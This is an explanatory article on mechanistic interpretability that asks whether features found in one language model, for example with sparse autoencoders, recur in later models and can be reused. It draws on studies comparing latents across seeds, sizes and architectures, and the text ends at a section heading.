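# Reusing discovered features to interpret later AI models

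## The argument that each discovered feature helps with later models

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Researchers look for features, the properties of an input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or a mention of chess in a text. Finding features takes much labour and computing power, and developers replace their models every year or two, so the value of the work depends heavily on whether an analysis of one model helps with the next. Chris Olah (2023), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Interpretability Dreams* that it does. Olah expected different networks to learn many of the same features, in which case each discovery gives researchers "a stable foothold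 in the future models we study".

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

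The individual numbers in that list don't necessarily mean anything on their own. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, they contribute $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2$ to the activation. How far a text's activation extends along the chess direction then indicates how strongly the text involves chess.

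The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any chemical structure that a protein-folding program might use before chemists have noticed it. They loosely adopted the third, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition is also awkward for an argument about reuse, because a property that only one model represents would not be a feature, and "features recur" would be nearly true by definition. It is safer to call a feature any property of the input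 that a model represents internally, usually modelled as a direction, and to leave open whether a second model represents it too.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Going through a network's neurons one by one is not enough to find its features, because many neurons respond to more than one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

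Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. In one toy model from Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions, with their directions arranged like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also shows up at strength cos 72°, about 0.31, along each neighbour's direction. The network can still work if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Neighbours then rarely occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out the weak false signals.

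Superposition hides the features from a researcher, since the directions outnumber the coordinates and nobody knows in advance where they point. A widely used tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model a few months after Olah's note. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

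$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the list to zero. In Lieberum and colleagues' version, it keeps an entry if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction, and $f(x)$ gives the amount of each direction in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active entry.

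A made-up example with two dimensions and three dictionary entries shows what the penalty does. Let the directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder use the same three vectors as its rows, with no biases and a threshold of 4.5 for every entry. For the activation $x = (3.1, 3.9)$, the encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 4.98$. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so $f(x) = (0, 0, 4.98)$ and the reconstruction is $4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(2.99, 3.98)$, with a squared error of 0.02. The alternative $f = (3.1, 3.9, 0)$ would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but with two active entries. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per active entry, the total loss is 0.12 for the imperfect reconstruction and 0.20 for the perfect one, so training favours the imperfect one. This preference comes from the assumption that few features are present at once,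 not from anything in $x$ itself.

Each dictionary entry, with its encoder row and decoder column, is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish what an SAE learns from the features that the language model is supposed to contain; earlier papers had used "feature" for both. An SAE may split one feature across several latents, as Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* A more specific latent may also absorb part of a general one, so that the general latent stays at zero in cases where it should be active. A list of latents is therefore only evidence about a model's features.

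To be useful to a person, a latent also needs a label, a short description of what it responds to. One low-effort method, used in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), is to run a large body of text through the model and keep the five distinct tokens that activated each latent most strongly. Other pipelines have a language model write the description. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses automatically written labels such as "Chess-related terminology and figures". Either way, the label summarises the inputs that activate a latent, not what the model then does with the latent's direction.

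### Why an analysis goes out of date

Suppose the third latent in the example has the chess label, and the developer replaces the model. The old dictionary may be useless even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every part of a transformer that reads from or adds to the residual stream does so through a linear transformation, so one could transform the whole stream, adjust all those matrices to compensate, and get "an identical function with completely different coordinates".

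Rotating the two-dimensional example by a quarter turn moves the chess direction from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and the activation from $(3.1, 3.9)$ to $(-3.9, 3.1)$. The old encoder now computes $-3.9$, $3.1$ and $0.14$. None of these exceeds the threshold of 4.5, so every latent is zero, although chess is as strongly present as before.

In practice the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. A few carry unusually large values, which Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. But Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it gives no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent chess in the same place. A real successor also differs from its predecessor by much more than a rotation. Its developer may have used different data and a different architecture, its activations may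 have a different number of entries, and it may represent chess differently or hardly at all.

By default, researchers start again with each new model, training new SAEs, writing new labels and checking that the labels are right. Puri and colleagues call this repeated work a "transparency tax". For the Gemma 2 family of models, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A successor to Gemma 2 would need much of this work again unless some of it could be reused.

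The models do not stay in service for long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates, Claude 3 Sonnet went out of service in July 2025, seventeen months after the date in its identifier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted fourteen months, until 30 November 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that one downside of retiring models is that researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies". The company has committed to preserving the weights, so those who hold them may still be able to check an old analysis, even though it describes a model that Anthropic no longer serves.

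### Olah's note and the "periodic table"

Olah's note of 24 May 2023 is mostly about what mechanistic interpretability might achieve once it has dealt with superposition. Olah was concerned about scale, since a large model has millions of neurons and probably many more features. He hoped to build on several kinds of larger structure, including universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits (features together with the weights that connect them). If the hypothesis holds, work on one model transfers to others. Olah thought it likely to be "true to at least some extent", inferred that identifying universal features is very valuable, and then wrote the sentence about footholds.

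The note is heavily hedged, and quoting the foothold line alone leaves this out. Olah asked readers to treat the note as ideas shared informally by a colleague, warned that mistakes were "very possible", and called its contents "extremely speculative and uncertain". The overview at the start of *Interpretability Dreams* adds the condition that the networks be "trained on similar domains". Two chatbots trained largely on web text would meet this condition, but a chatbot and a model of protein sequences probably would not.

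"Each feature" is best read as each *universal* feature, since the sentence just before it concerns universal features. Olah and colleagues had defined a universal feature in 2020 as one that reliably forms across different models and tasks. Researchers can't establish this from a single model, so they have to look for a newly discovered feature in other models to learn whether it gives them a foothold.

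Olah presented the note as a collection of older ideas, and this one comes from *Zoom In*. That article modeled its three claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong claim even at that risk. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their evidence for the last claim, universality, was a few low-level features that they had seen in several vision models, and they called it "anecdotal".

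"Zoom In" suggests that interpretability would still be possible if universality failed, but would become a different kind of science. In the best case, researchers could assemble a "periodic table of visual features" and find its entries in model after model. Puri and colleagues propose something similar for language models, a labelled dictionary that many models would share. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Anthropic's retirement dates suggest that they have not stopped. There could also be intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others from scratch.

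Olah's two statements of 2023 fit different points on this scale. "True to at least some extent" suggests an intermediate case, while "stable foothold" suggests something closer to the periodic table. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post that shared *Interpretability Dreams*, expected an outcome nearer the unfavourable end, with interpretations needing to be reworked when the same model is retrained from different initial conditions. The commenter wanted researchers to look for kinds of models that vary less between training runs.

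The chemical analogy also makes reusing features look easier than it is. A chemist can identify an element in any sample because the number of protons determines which element it is. Features have no agreed equivalent of that number, so even if they all recurred in later models, someone would still have to decide which direction in the new model is the old feature.

### Four premises

The step from "universality is partly true" to "each discovery helps with later models" needs more than universality. Spelled out, it rests on four premises:

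1. Features recur. Later models represent many of the features that researchers found in earlier ones.
2. Researchers can recognise a known feature in a new model for less than it cost to discover.
3. The feature keeps its meaning and its causal role, so that it responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on what the model does.
4. Known features make the unknown parts of a new model easier to find and interpret.

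Only the first is explicit in the foothold passage, and even that is a matter of degree. *Zoom In* set a demanding standard for it, under which researchers would characterise several features closely and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form across many models. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs, so a comparison that only counts joint responses could lead researchers to treat them as the same feature.

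The second premise is about how much work reuse saves. Let $D$ be the work needed to discover a feature from scratch, $m$ the work needed to look for a known one in the new model, and $p$ the chance that the search succeeds. Looking first takes $m + (1-p)D$ on average, which is less than $D$ only when $m < pD$. SAEs make this comparison harder because one training run yields thousands of latents, so each one takes little work to discover. The old catalogue saves far more work if it lets researchers skip training a new SAE. If they must train one anyway to see what is new in the model, the catalogue saves only some labelling and checking.

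Quick recognition of known features can also go wrong, as an example in Olah's note shows, though the note uses it for another purpose. Image classifiers reliably contain a detector for dog heads. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A probe, meaning a direction fitted to read off whether a concept is present, will therefore find a "dog detector" in that earlier layer, even though the layer may have no dog-head feature yet. A researcher with "dog head" on a list of known features could then record that feature as found there.

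The third premise depends largely on what "the same feature" means. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish comparisons of two latents by their decoder directions, by the inputs that activate them, by their effects on the model's output and by their verbal descriptions, and note that these comparisons can give different results. Monitoring a model for signs of deception requires a feature that responds to the same situations as before, while steering a model, by adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour, requires a direction that has the same effects. A direction that tracked one model's own false statements might respond to any story about a liar in the next model, and the old label, "deception", would still seem correct.

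A new model is interesting largely for what its predecessors could not do, and the first three premises don't cover that. The fourth premise has some support in how circuits work. According to *Zoom In*, a weight becomes meaningful once one knows which features it connects. Someone who has identified the curve detectors in a vision model can see that an unfamiliar neuron in the next layer takes positive input from curves arranged in a ring, and guess that it detects circles. Features also come in families, groups that vary along some dimension such as angle, so a few known members suggest where to look for the rest.

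However, Olah's own note warns that someone who searches a network with a plausible hypothesis in mind will easily find illusory support for it, because so much of what the network computes correlates with the hypothesis. Olah therefore built up from small parts instead of starting with the questions researchers most want answered. A catalogue of features from earlier models provides many plausible hypotheses. It may help researchers find the new parts of a later model, or it may lead them to mislabel those parts as features they already know.

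### A weak claim and a strong one

These premises can hold to very different degrees, and the sentence about footholds can be read as either a weak claim or a much stronger one. The weak claim is that some features recur and that knowing them saves some work on the next model. It requires the first three premises to hold only for some features, and it barely depends on the fourth. It would still hold if most of what matters in a new model turned out to be new.

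The strong claim is that researchers are building a lasting catalogue of features. For this to be true, most of the important features must persist through many generations of models, their labels must stay correct without anyone redoing the original work each time, and researchers must have a workable way to add new features. Even if 90 per cent of entries survived each change of model, only about 59 per cent would remain after five changes, and researchers would have to check the entries to find out which ones.

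The weak claim is enough for a researcher who wants a head start. Olah's larger hope was to support statements such as "a model will never lie", and the note tentatively suggests that researchers might be able to cover everything a model could do by enumerating a complete set of features. A partial set of old features would not be enough for that, because the lie might depend on a missing feature.

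## How often separately trained models learn the same features

How often features recur depends on what counts as the same feature. Researchers can compare two latents by the inputs that activate them, by their directions (after translating one model's coordinates into the other's), by their effects on the output or by their labels. Suvorikova and colleagues define the first three comparisons mathematically and prove that two latents can match by one and not by another. Their proofs concern SAEs trained on a single model, where all directions share one coordinate system, so these mismatches don't come from differences between models.

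### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a model represents chess along one direction, $g$, with a strength $z$ that is low for a passing mention and high for the full record of a game. Two latents have the direction $g$, but one is active only when $z$ is 2 or less and the other only when $z$ is above 2. Together they reconstruct the activation exactly. No token activates both latents, although the label "chess" would suit either.

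Conversely, two latents can have identical activations even though their directions are unrelated. Suppose that a model has perpendicular directions for French and for accented letters, and that both are always present in equal strength in a researcher's sample of text. A latent for French and a latent for accents will then have identical activations. The researcher could distinguish them only by using a different sample, one with some Spanish or with some French typed without accents.

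To compare effects, let $h_j$ and $h_k$ be the activations of two latents, $d_j$ and $d_k$ their decoder directions, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over inputs. Let $r_j$ be the square root of the average of $h_j^2$, and $r_k$ the same for $h_k$. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how far the two are active together by

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{r_j\, r_k},$$

which is 0 for latents that are never active together and 1 for latents whose activations are proportional. If a fixed matrix $J$ approximates how the later layers turn a small change in the activation into a change in the output, then the similarity between the effects of removing each latent is

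$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k).$$

The cosine in this formula is between the directions after the later layers transform them, and it can differ greatly from the cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the two latents point along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$. The cosine between them is 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

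Monitoring with an old feature therefore depends on $\rho$, while steering depends on the cosine after applying $J$, because steering adds a direction whether or not the latent is active.

Trained SAEs also disagree in this way. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAE designs by training each on one image model, CLIP, from three random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's initial weights and other random choices). One design, MP-SAE, did better than a standard one on the average cosine between matched directions (0.694 against 0.525) but worse on the correlation between their activations (0.276 against 0.417). The more reliable design for finding "the same features" therefore depends on the test.

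### Matching latents by their activations

Features in different models are easiest to compare by their activations, because a latent's activation is a single number per token in any model. Their directions may not be directly comparable. If one model's residual stream has 512 dimensions and another's has 768, the cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined.

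A researcher runs both models on the same text and records every latent's activation at every token. The models must use the same tokeniser so that the tokens line up. The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation between each latent in the first model and each latent in the second. This measure subtracts each latent's mean and divides by its spread, so it isn't affected if one model's activations are on a larger scale.

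*SharedSAE* (2026) includes zero activations when it correlates latents from two models, because dropping them would hide real disagreements, where a token activates one latent and not the other. For example, in a made-up text of ten tokens, a latent in model A has activations of 5, 3 and 4 on the third, seventh and ninth tokens, and a latent in model B has activations of 10, 8 and 6 on the third, ninth and tenth. All their other activations are zero. On the two tokens where both are active, B's value is exactly twice A's, so the correlation is 1. Over all ten tokens it is only 0.75, because each latent is active once without the other.

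Next, the researcher pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that correlates with it best. The best of many candidates will correlate fairly well by chance, so the score needs a baseline. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) searched almost 590,000 latents for each match, then repeated the search in a random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a stricter baseline for neurons. They mixed the neurons in each layer of the second model using a random matrix, which is roughly a random rotation. This keeps nearly all the information in the layer but removes the original neurons, so a neuron that beats the baseline matches another neuron and not just the layer as a whole.

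Best-match pairing can match several latents in A to the same latent in B, which makes the scores higher than strict one-to-one pairing could achieve. Its results also depend on the direction of the search. Searching from the old model to the new one indicates how much of an old catalogue reappears in the new model, while searching from new to old indicates how much of the new model the catalogue covers. This coverage could be low even if every old feature reappears. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in both directions, but their two models were similar in size.

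### Comparing the geometry of matched latents

A list of matched pairs doesn't show whether the latents relate to one another in the same way across models. The latent for Monday might lie close to the one for Tuesday and far from the one for chess in both models, or in only one. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared the decoder directions of all the matched latents as a set, using two measures that rotation doesn't affect.

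Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between representations in one model with the corresponding distances in another. Suppose the distance from Monday to Tuesday is 0.4 in one model, from Monday to chess 1.2, and from Tuesday to chess 1.3, while the same distances in the other model are 0.9, 1.5 and 1.6. The order of the three distances is the same in both models, so the rank correlation between the two lists is 1, whatever coordinates each model uses.

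Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is more permissive. It reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation, then finds weighted combinations of one model's axes that correlate with weighted combinations of the other's across the matched latents. The score is the average correlation of the best combinations. Since the weights can stretch some axes and shrink others, two sets may score well on SVCCA even if the distances between directions differ from one set to the other.

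Lan and colleagues took pairs of models that share a tokeniser, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and matched latents between each pair of layers over 22,500 tokens of web text (30,000 for the smaller Pythia models, which are open models made for research). They discarded pairs of latents whose most activating tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that shared no word among their top five tokens. They also removed matches that paired several latents with the same partner. About 20 per cent of the pairs typically remained.

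Among these, layer 11 of the 2B model and layer 21 of the 9B model had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. When the researchers shuffled the pairings, the scores fell to 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers generally agreed best, and the first layer of each model never did better than chance. Layer 25 of two Llama models from Meta had an SVCCA score of 0.3, with only 7 per cent of the pairs remaining.

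Some groups of related latents scored well when compared separately. Between two Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion latents had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled, and 126 pairs of calendar latents scored 0.65, compared with 0.07. Between a first-generation and a second-generation Gemma model, 21 pairs of country latents scored 0.39, compared with 0.17, a difference that was not quite statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

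These results cover only latents that already matched, and exclude the other 80 per cent. The filters kept only pairs that shared a word, so the pairs were similar in meaning before anyone measured their geometry. Even for these pairs, an RSA score of 0.195 means the pattern of distances is only loosely similar across models. Lan and colleagues also found that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of 0.03, so the first two tests of sameness can give conflicting results across models too.

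SAEs can find simple latents even in a model with random weights, because the text itself has regularities. As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs of a normal Pythia-70m with SAEs of a randomised copy. The similarity scores were very low, and only 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters. The low scores suggest that most of the similarity between trained models comes from what they learn. The survival rate is weaker evidence, because the SAEs in this control had little training, and with SAEs of that quality only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs survived even between normal models.

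### From curve detectors to universal neurons

The early evidence for recurring features came from individual neurons in vision models. Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, each responds most to curves of one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, regardless of brightness, texture or colour, and together these neurons cover every orientation. Researchers on the same project found curve-detecting neurons in every vision model they examined in detail. They identified these neurons by inspection, which is persuasive for a feature as distinctive as a curve but gives no estimate of how many other features recur.

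The best-known case in language models is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and an induction head continues earlier patterns. If "arov" followed "Kasp" earlier in a text, the head makes "arov" more likely after the next "Kasp". Gurnee and colleagues cite induction heads, and "successor heads" that other researchers found later, as components that recur across language models. But an induction head is a mechanism that works on any repeated sequence, so its recurrence is little evidence of whether models share a feature for chess.

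Gurnee and colleagues counted the neurons that recur across five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed only in random seed. They chose these conditions as the most favourable for finding overlap, expecting larger differences between models to reduce it. They ran each copy on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the corresponding average for the rotated baseline and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, while acknowledging that no principled threshold exists.

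In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2, a difference that surprised the researchers. A neuron that had a good match in one of the other separately trained copies usually had a good match in all of them. The universal neurons were also easier to understand than the rest. Most were inactive on nearly all inputs and strongly active on a few, as one would expect of a neuron that represents a single feature. Some responded to individual letters, others to a comma in the previous position or to medical text.

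Superposition could explain why the share is only 1 to 5 per cent, even if the first premise is true. If most features are spread over many neurons, two models could represent the same features and still have few neurons in common. SAEs made it possible to test this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues correlated the activations of latents from two one-layer language models and found latents in one that were active on the same concepts as latents in the other. Lan and colleagues later used their matching method. One-layer models are much simpler than the models people use, so the result is better evidence that latents can be matched than of how common such matches are.

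### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison, between models with different architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models use the same tokeniser and were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia latent, looked for the best match in any Mamba layer.

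The average best correlation was 0.681. To interpret this number, they repeated the search with smaller differences between the two sides:

| What Wang and colleagues changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's training seed | 0.806 |
| The model's training seed | 0.725 |
| The architecture | 0.681 |
| Random SAE in place of Mamba's | Below 0.196 (99% confidence) |

Two SAEs trained on the same model score well below 1, so much of the mismatch occurs even when the model stays the same. Using a different measure, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs trained on one Llama model shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Retraining the model lowers the average score by 0.08, and also changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.04. These effects may not add up exactly, but architecture seems to have a fairly small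 effect.

Correlations varied widely around the average. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, and more than 55 per cent had one above 0.7. Neurons matched much less well, as the superposition explanation predicts, with fewer than 15 per cent having a partner above 0.4. Partners tended to be at the same relative depth, so a latent in Pythia's layer 4 would most often match one near Mamba's layer 8.

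Wang and colleagues also found that, for more than 60 per cent of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the retrained Pythia. They take this to mean that these latents are consistently present in both architectures. However, a latent with no close match in either Mamba or the retrained Pythia would also show a difference near zero, so the 60 per cent measures how often changing the architecture made little difference to the best match, not how many features recurred.

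A higher correlation does not always mean a closer match in meaning. When the researchers inspected pairs by hand, they found that correlation also depends on how complex a feature is. Latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, which is unsurprising for a fixed string of words. Another pair had a correlation of only about 0.3. One latent responded to the concept of being and the other to "was" together with the word before it, though a person might give both a similar label. Safety researchers most want to carry over abstract features, but a threshold strict enough to exclude accidental matches may also exclude many of these features.

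All of this evidence comes from models trained on the same or similar text. Wang and colleagues confirmed their findings on 2.8-billion-parameter versions of both models, which are still small. Their result supports a moderate form of the first premise, in which a substantial share of latents have a close match in the other model, many more have a rough match, and some have no clear match.

### Why a matching dictionary can fail in another model

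An SAE trained on one model generally doesn't work on another, even if the two models share features. Its encoder is tied to the first model's coordinates, and in different coordinates every latent can be inactive, as happened after the quarter turn in the earlier example. The difference in coordinates doesn't affect correlation matching, because each model has its own SAE and the researcher compares only the latents' activations.

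In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructs the activations of other copies, using nine copies trained from different seeds. McCann measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. When McCann applied one copy's SAE directly to the others, mean explained variance was 0.75 near the input but negative from the third layer onward, falling as low as $-2.11$. After McCann aligned each pair of models with a rotation fitted to a single batch of their activations, the same SAE reached 0.85 to 0.99.

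The fitted rotations looked like random ones. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from the identity matrix $I$ (which leaves everything where it is) is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with $d = 512$ the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. McCann's average was 31.99, and the rotations' eigenvalues also followed the distribution expected of random rotations. So a feature's direction in one copy gives practically no hint of its direction in another.

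McCann presented these findings in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The decoder directions of SAEs from different copies seemed to agree, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, yet the SAEs failed when moved from one copy to another. McCann attributes this to the encoders reading from rotated coordinates while the decoders line up.

The cosines are hard to reconcile with the rotations. McCann compared the decoder directions without rotating either set first. If the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, a feature's direction in one should be nearly perpendicular to its direction in the other, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. Even the best match among several thousand unrelated directions would have a cosine below 0.2, far below 0.9. The decoder should also rotate with the coordinates, just as the encoder does, because it has to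 rebuild activations in the model's own coordinates.

The SAEs may have started from the same random decoder and moved little during training, in which case the cosines would reflect the shared starting point. This is a guess, because McCann doesn't state how the SAEs were initialised, but the cosines are not good evidence that the copies learned the same features. Lan and colleagues paired latents by activation and chose measures that ignore rotation, so McCann's post is wrong to list them among those who relied on decoder cosines.

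The failure of the unrotated SAE and its recovery don't depend on these cosines, but the recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. On a tiny model trained to match brackets, McCann also gave an SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can evidently reconstruct vectors that contain none of the features it learned, as long as their mean and covariance match those of real activations.

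A more direct test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a latent's activations in one copy and in another was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, between 15 and 51 per cent of latents exceeded 0.5. Wang and colleagues found a higher figure, 0.725, for retrained Pythia models, but they looked for the best partner in a newly trained SAE at any layer. McCann required the same latent to work at the same layer, which is what a researcher would need in order to reuse an old SAE without training a new one.

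### From a known feature to its circuit

If features recur, the weights that connect them might too, and a researcher who recognises one feature in a new model could use it to find the circuit around it. There is little direct evidence of this. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes the most detailed circuit for a known feature, the curve detectors in InceptionV1, based on the model's weights. The researchers used this account to build artificial curve neurons by hand, and these responded to synthetic curves much as the natural ones do. This is strong evidence for their account of InceptionV1, but because they built the second network themselves, it doesn't show that knowing the feature helps in a model someone else has trained.

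Wang and colleagues provide a better case, though it starts from a circuit rather than a single feature. In a transformer, induction takes two steps. An earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "arov" is marked with "Kasp". When "Kasp" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it. Knowing this, the researchers used their SAEs to look for the equivalent in Mamba and found a circuit with a similar structure.

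The researchers also found that Mamba, unlike the transformer, often writes the information about a token into its running state one position late, when it processes the next token. A small convolution layer that blends neighbouring tokens causes this delay. Someone who assumed that Mamba's circuit matched the transformer's exactly would have looked in the wrong position. The researchers knew from the transformer's circuit what to look for, but they still had to work out the details from Mamba itself. This is a single case, and measuring how much the old knowledge helped would require a second search by people who did not have it.

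Circuits may vary even between models that behave almost identically. McCann trained five copies of the small bracket-matching model, all with the same fixed input and output weights. McCann then searched for the best alignment of the copies' weights and used the first copy to predict how much removing each of ten components would harm the other four. The correlation between predicted and actual harm was 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 standard McCann had set beforehand. The copies gave nearly the same answers but divided the work among their components differently.

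Gurnee and colleagues also used recurrence to choose what to study. They looked for recurring patterns in the weights of neurons across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found neurons that change how confident the model is in its next prediction and others that effectively switch an attention head on or off. This approach requires comparing models before interpreting their neurons, so it helps researchers focus their effort, but they still have to analyse each new model.

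## How far a feature depends on the method that found it

Researchers can only reuse a feature in a later model if they would find it again in the original model. SAEs don't guarantee this, because their training starts from random weights and can produce a different dictionary each time. If a latent appears in only one of two dictionaries trained on the same model, failing to find it in a successor is little evidence that the successor lacks the feature.

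### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and text, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

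Their figure of 30 per cent shared latents comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) of Meta's Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Training more SAEs produced counterparts for more of the latents, but only slowly. With nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

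Many of these "orphan" latents are easy to interpret. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would be active. The algorithm matched it to a latent in the second SAE that responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no sign that anything was missing. Paulo and Belrose note that Olah's hope of a complete list of features seems to assume that a model has only one correct list. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list everything the model uses.

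The overlap also depended on the SAE's design and training. It fell when the SAE had more latents or more of them could be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs, which set negative entries to zero and penalize the sum of the rest, than for TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest entries for each token and set the others to zero. This difference remained when the two types had the same number of active latents.

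### How often each latent reappears

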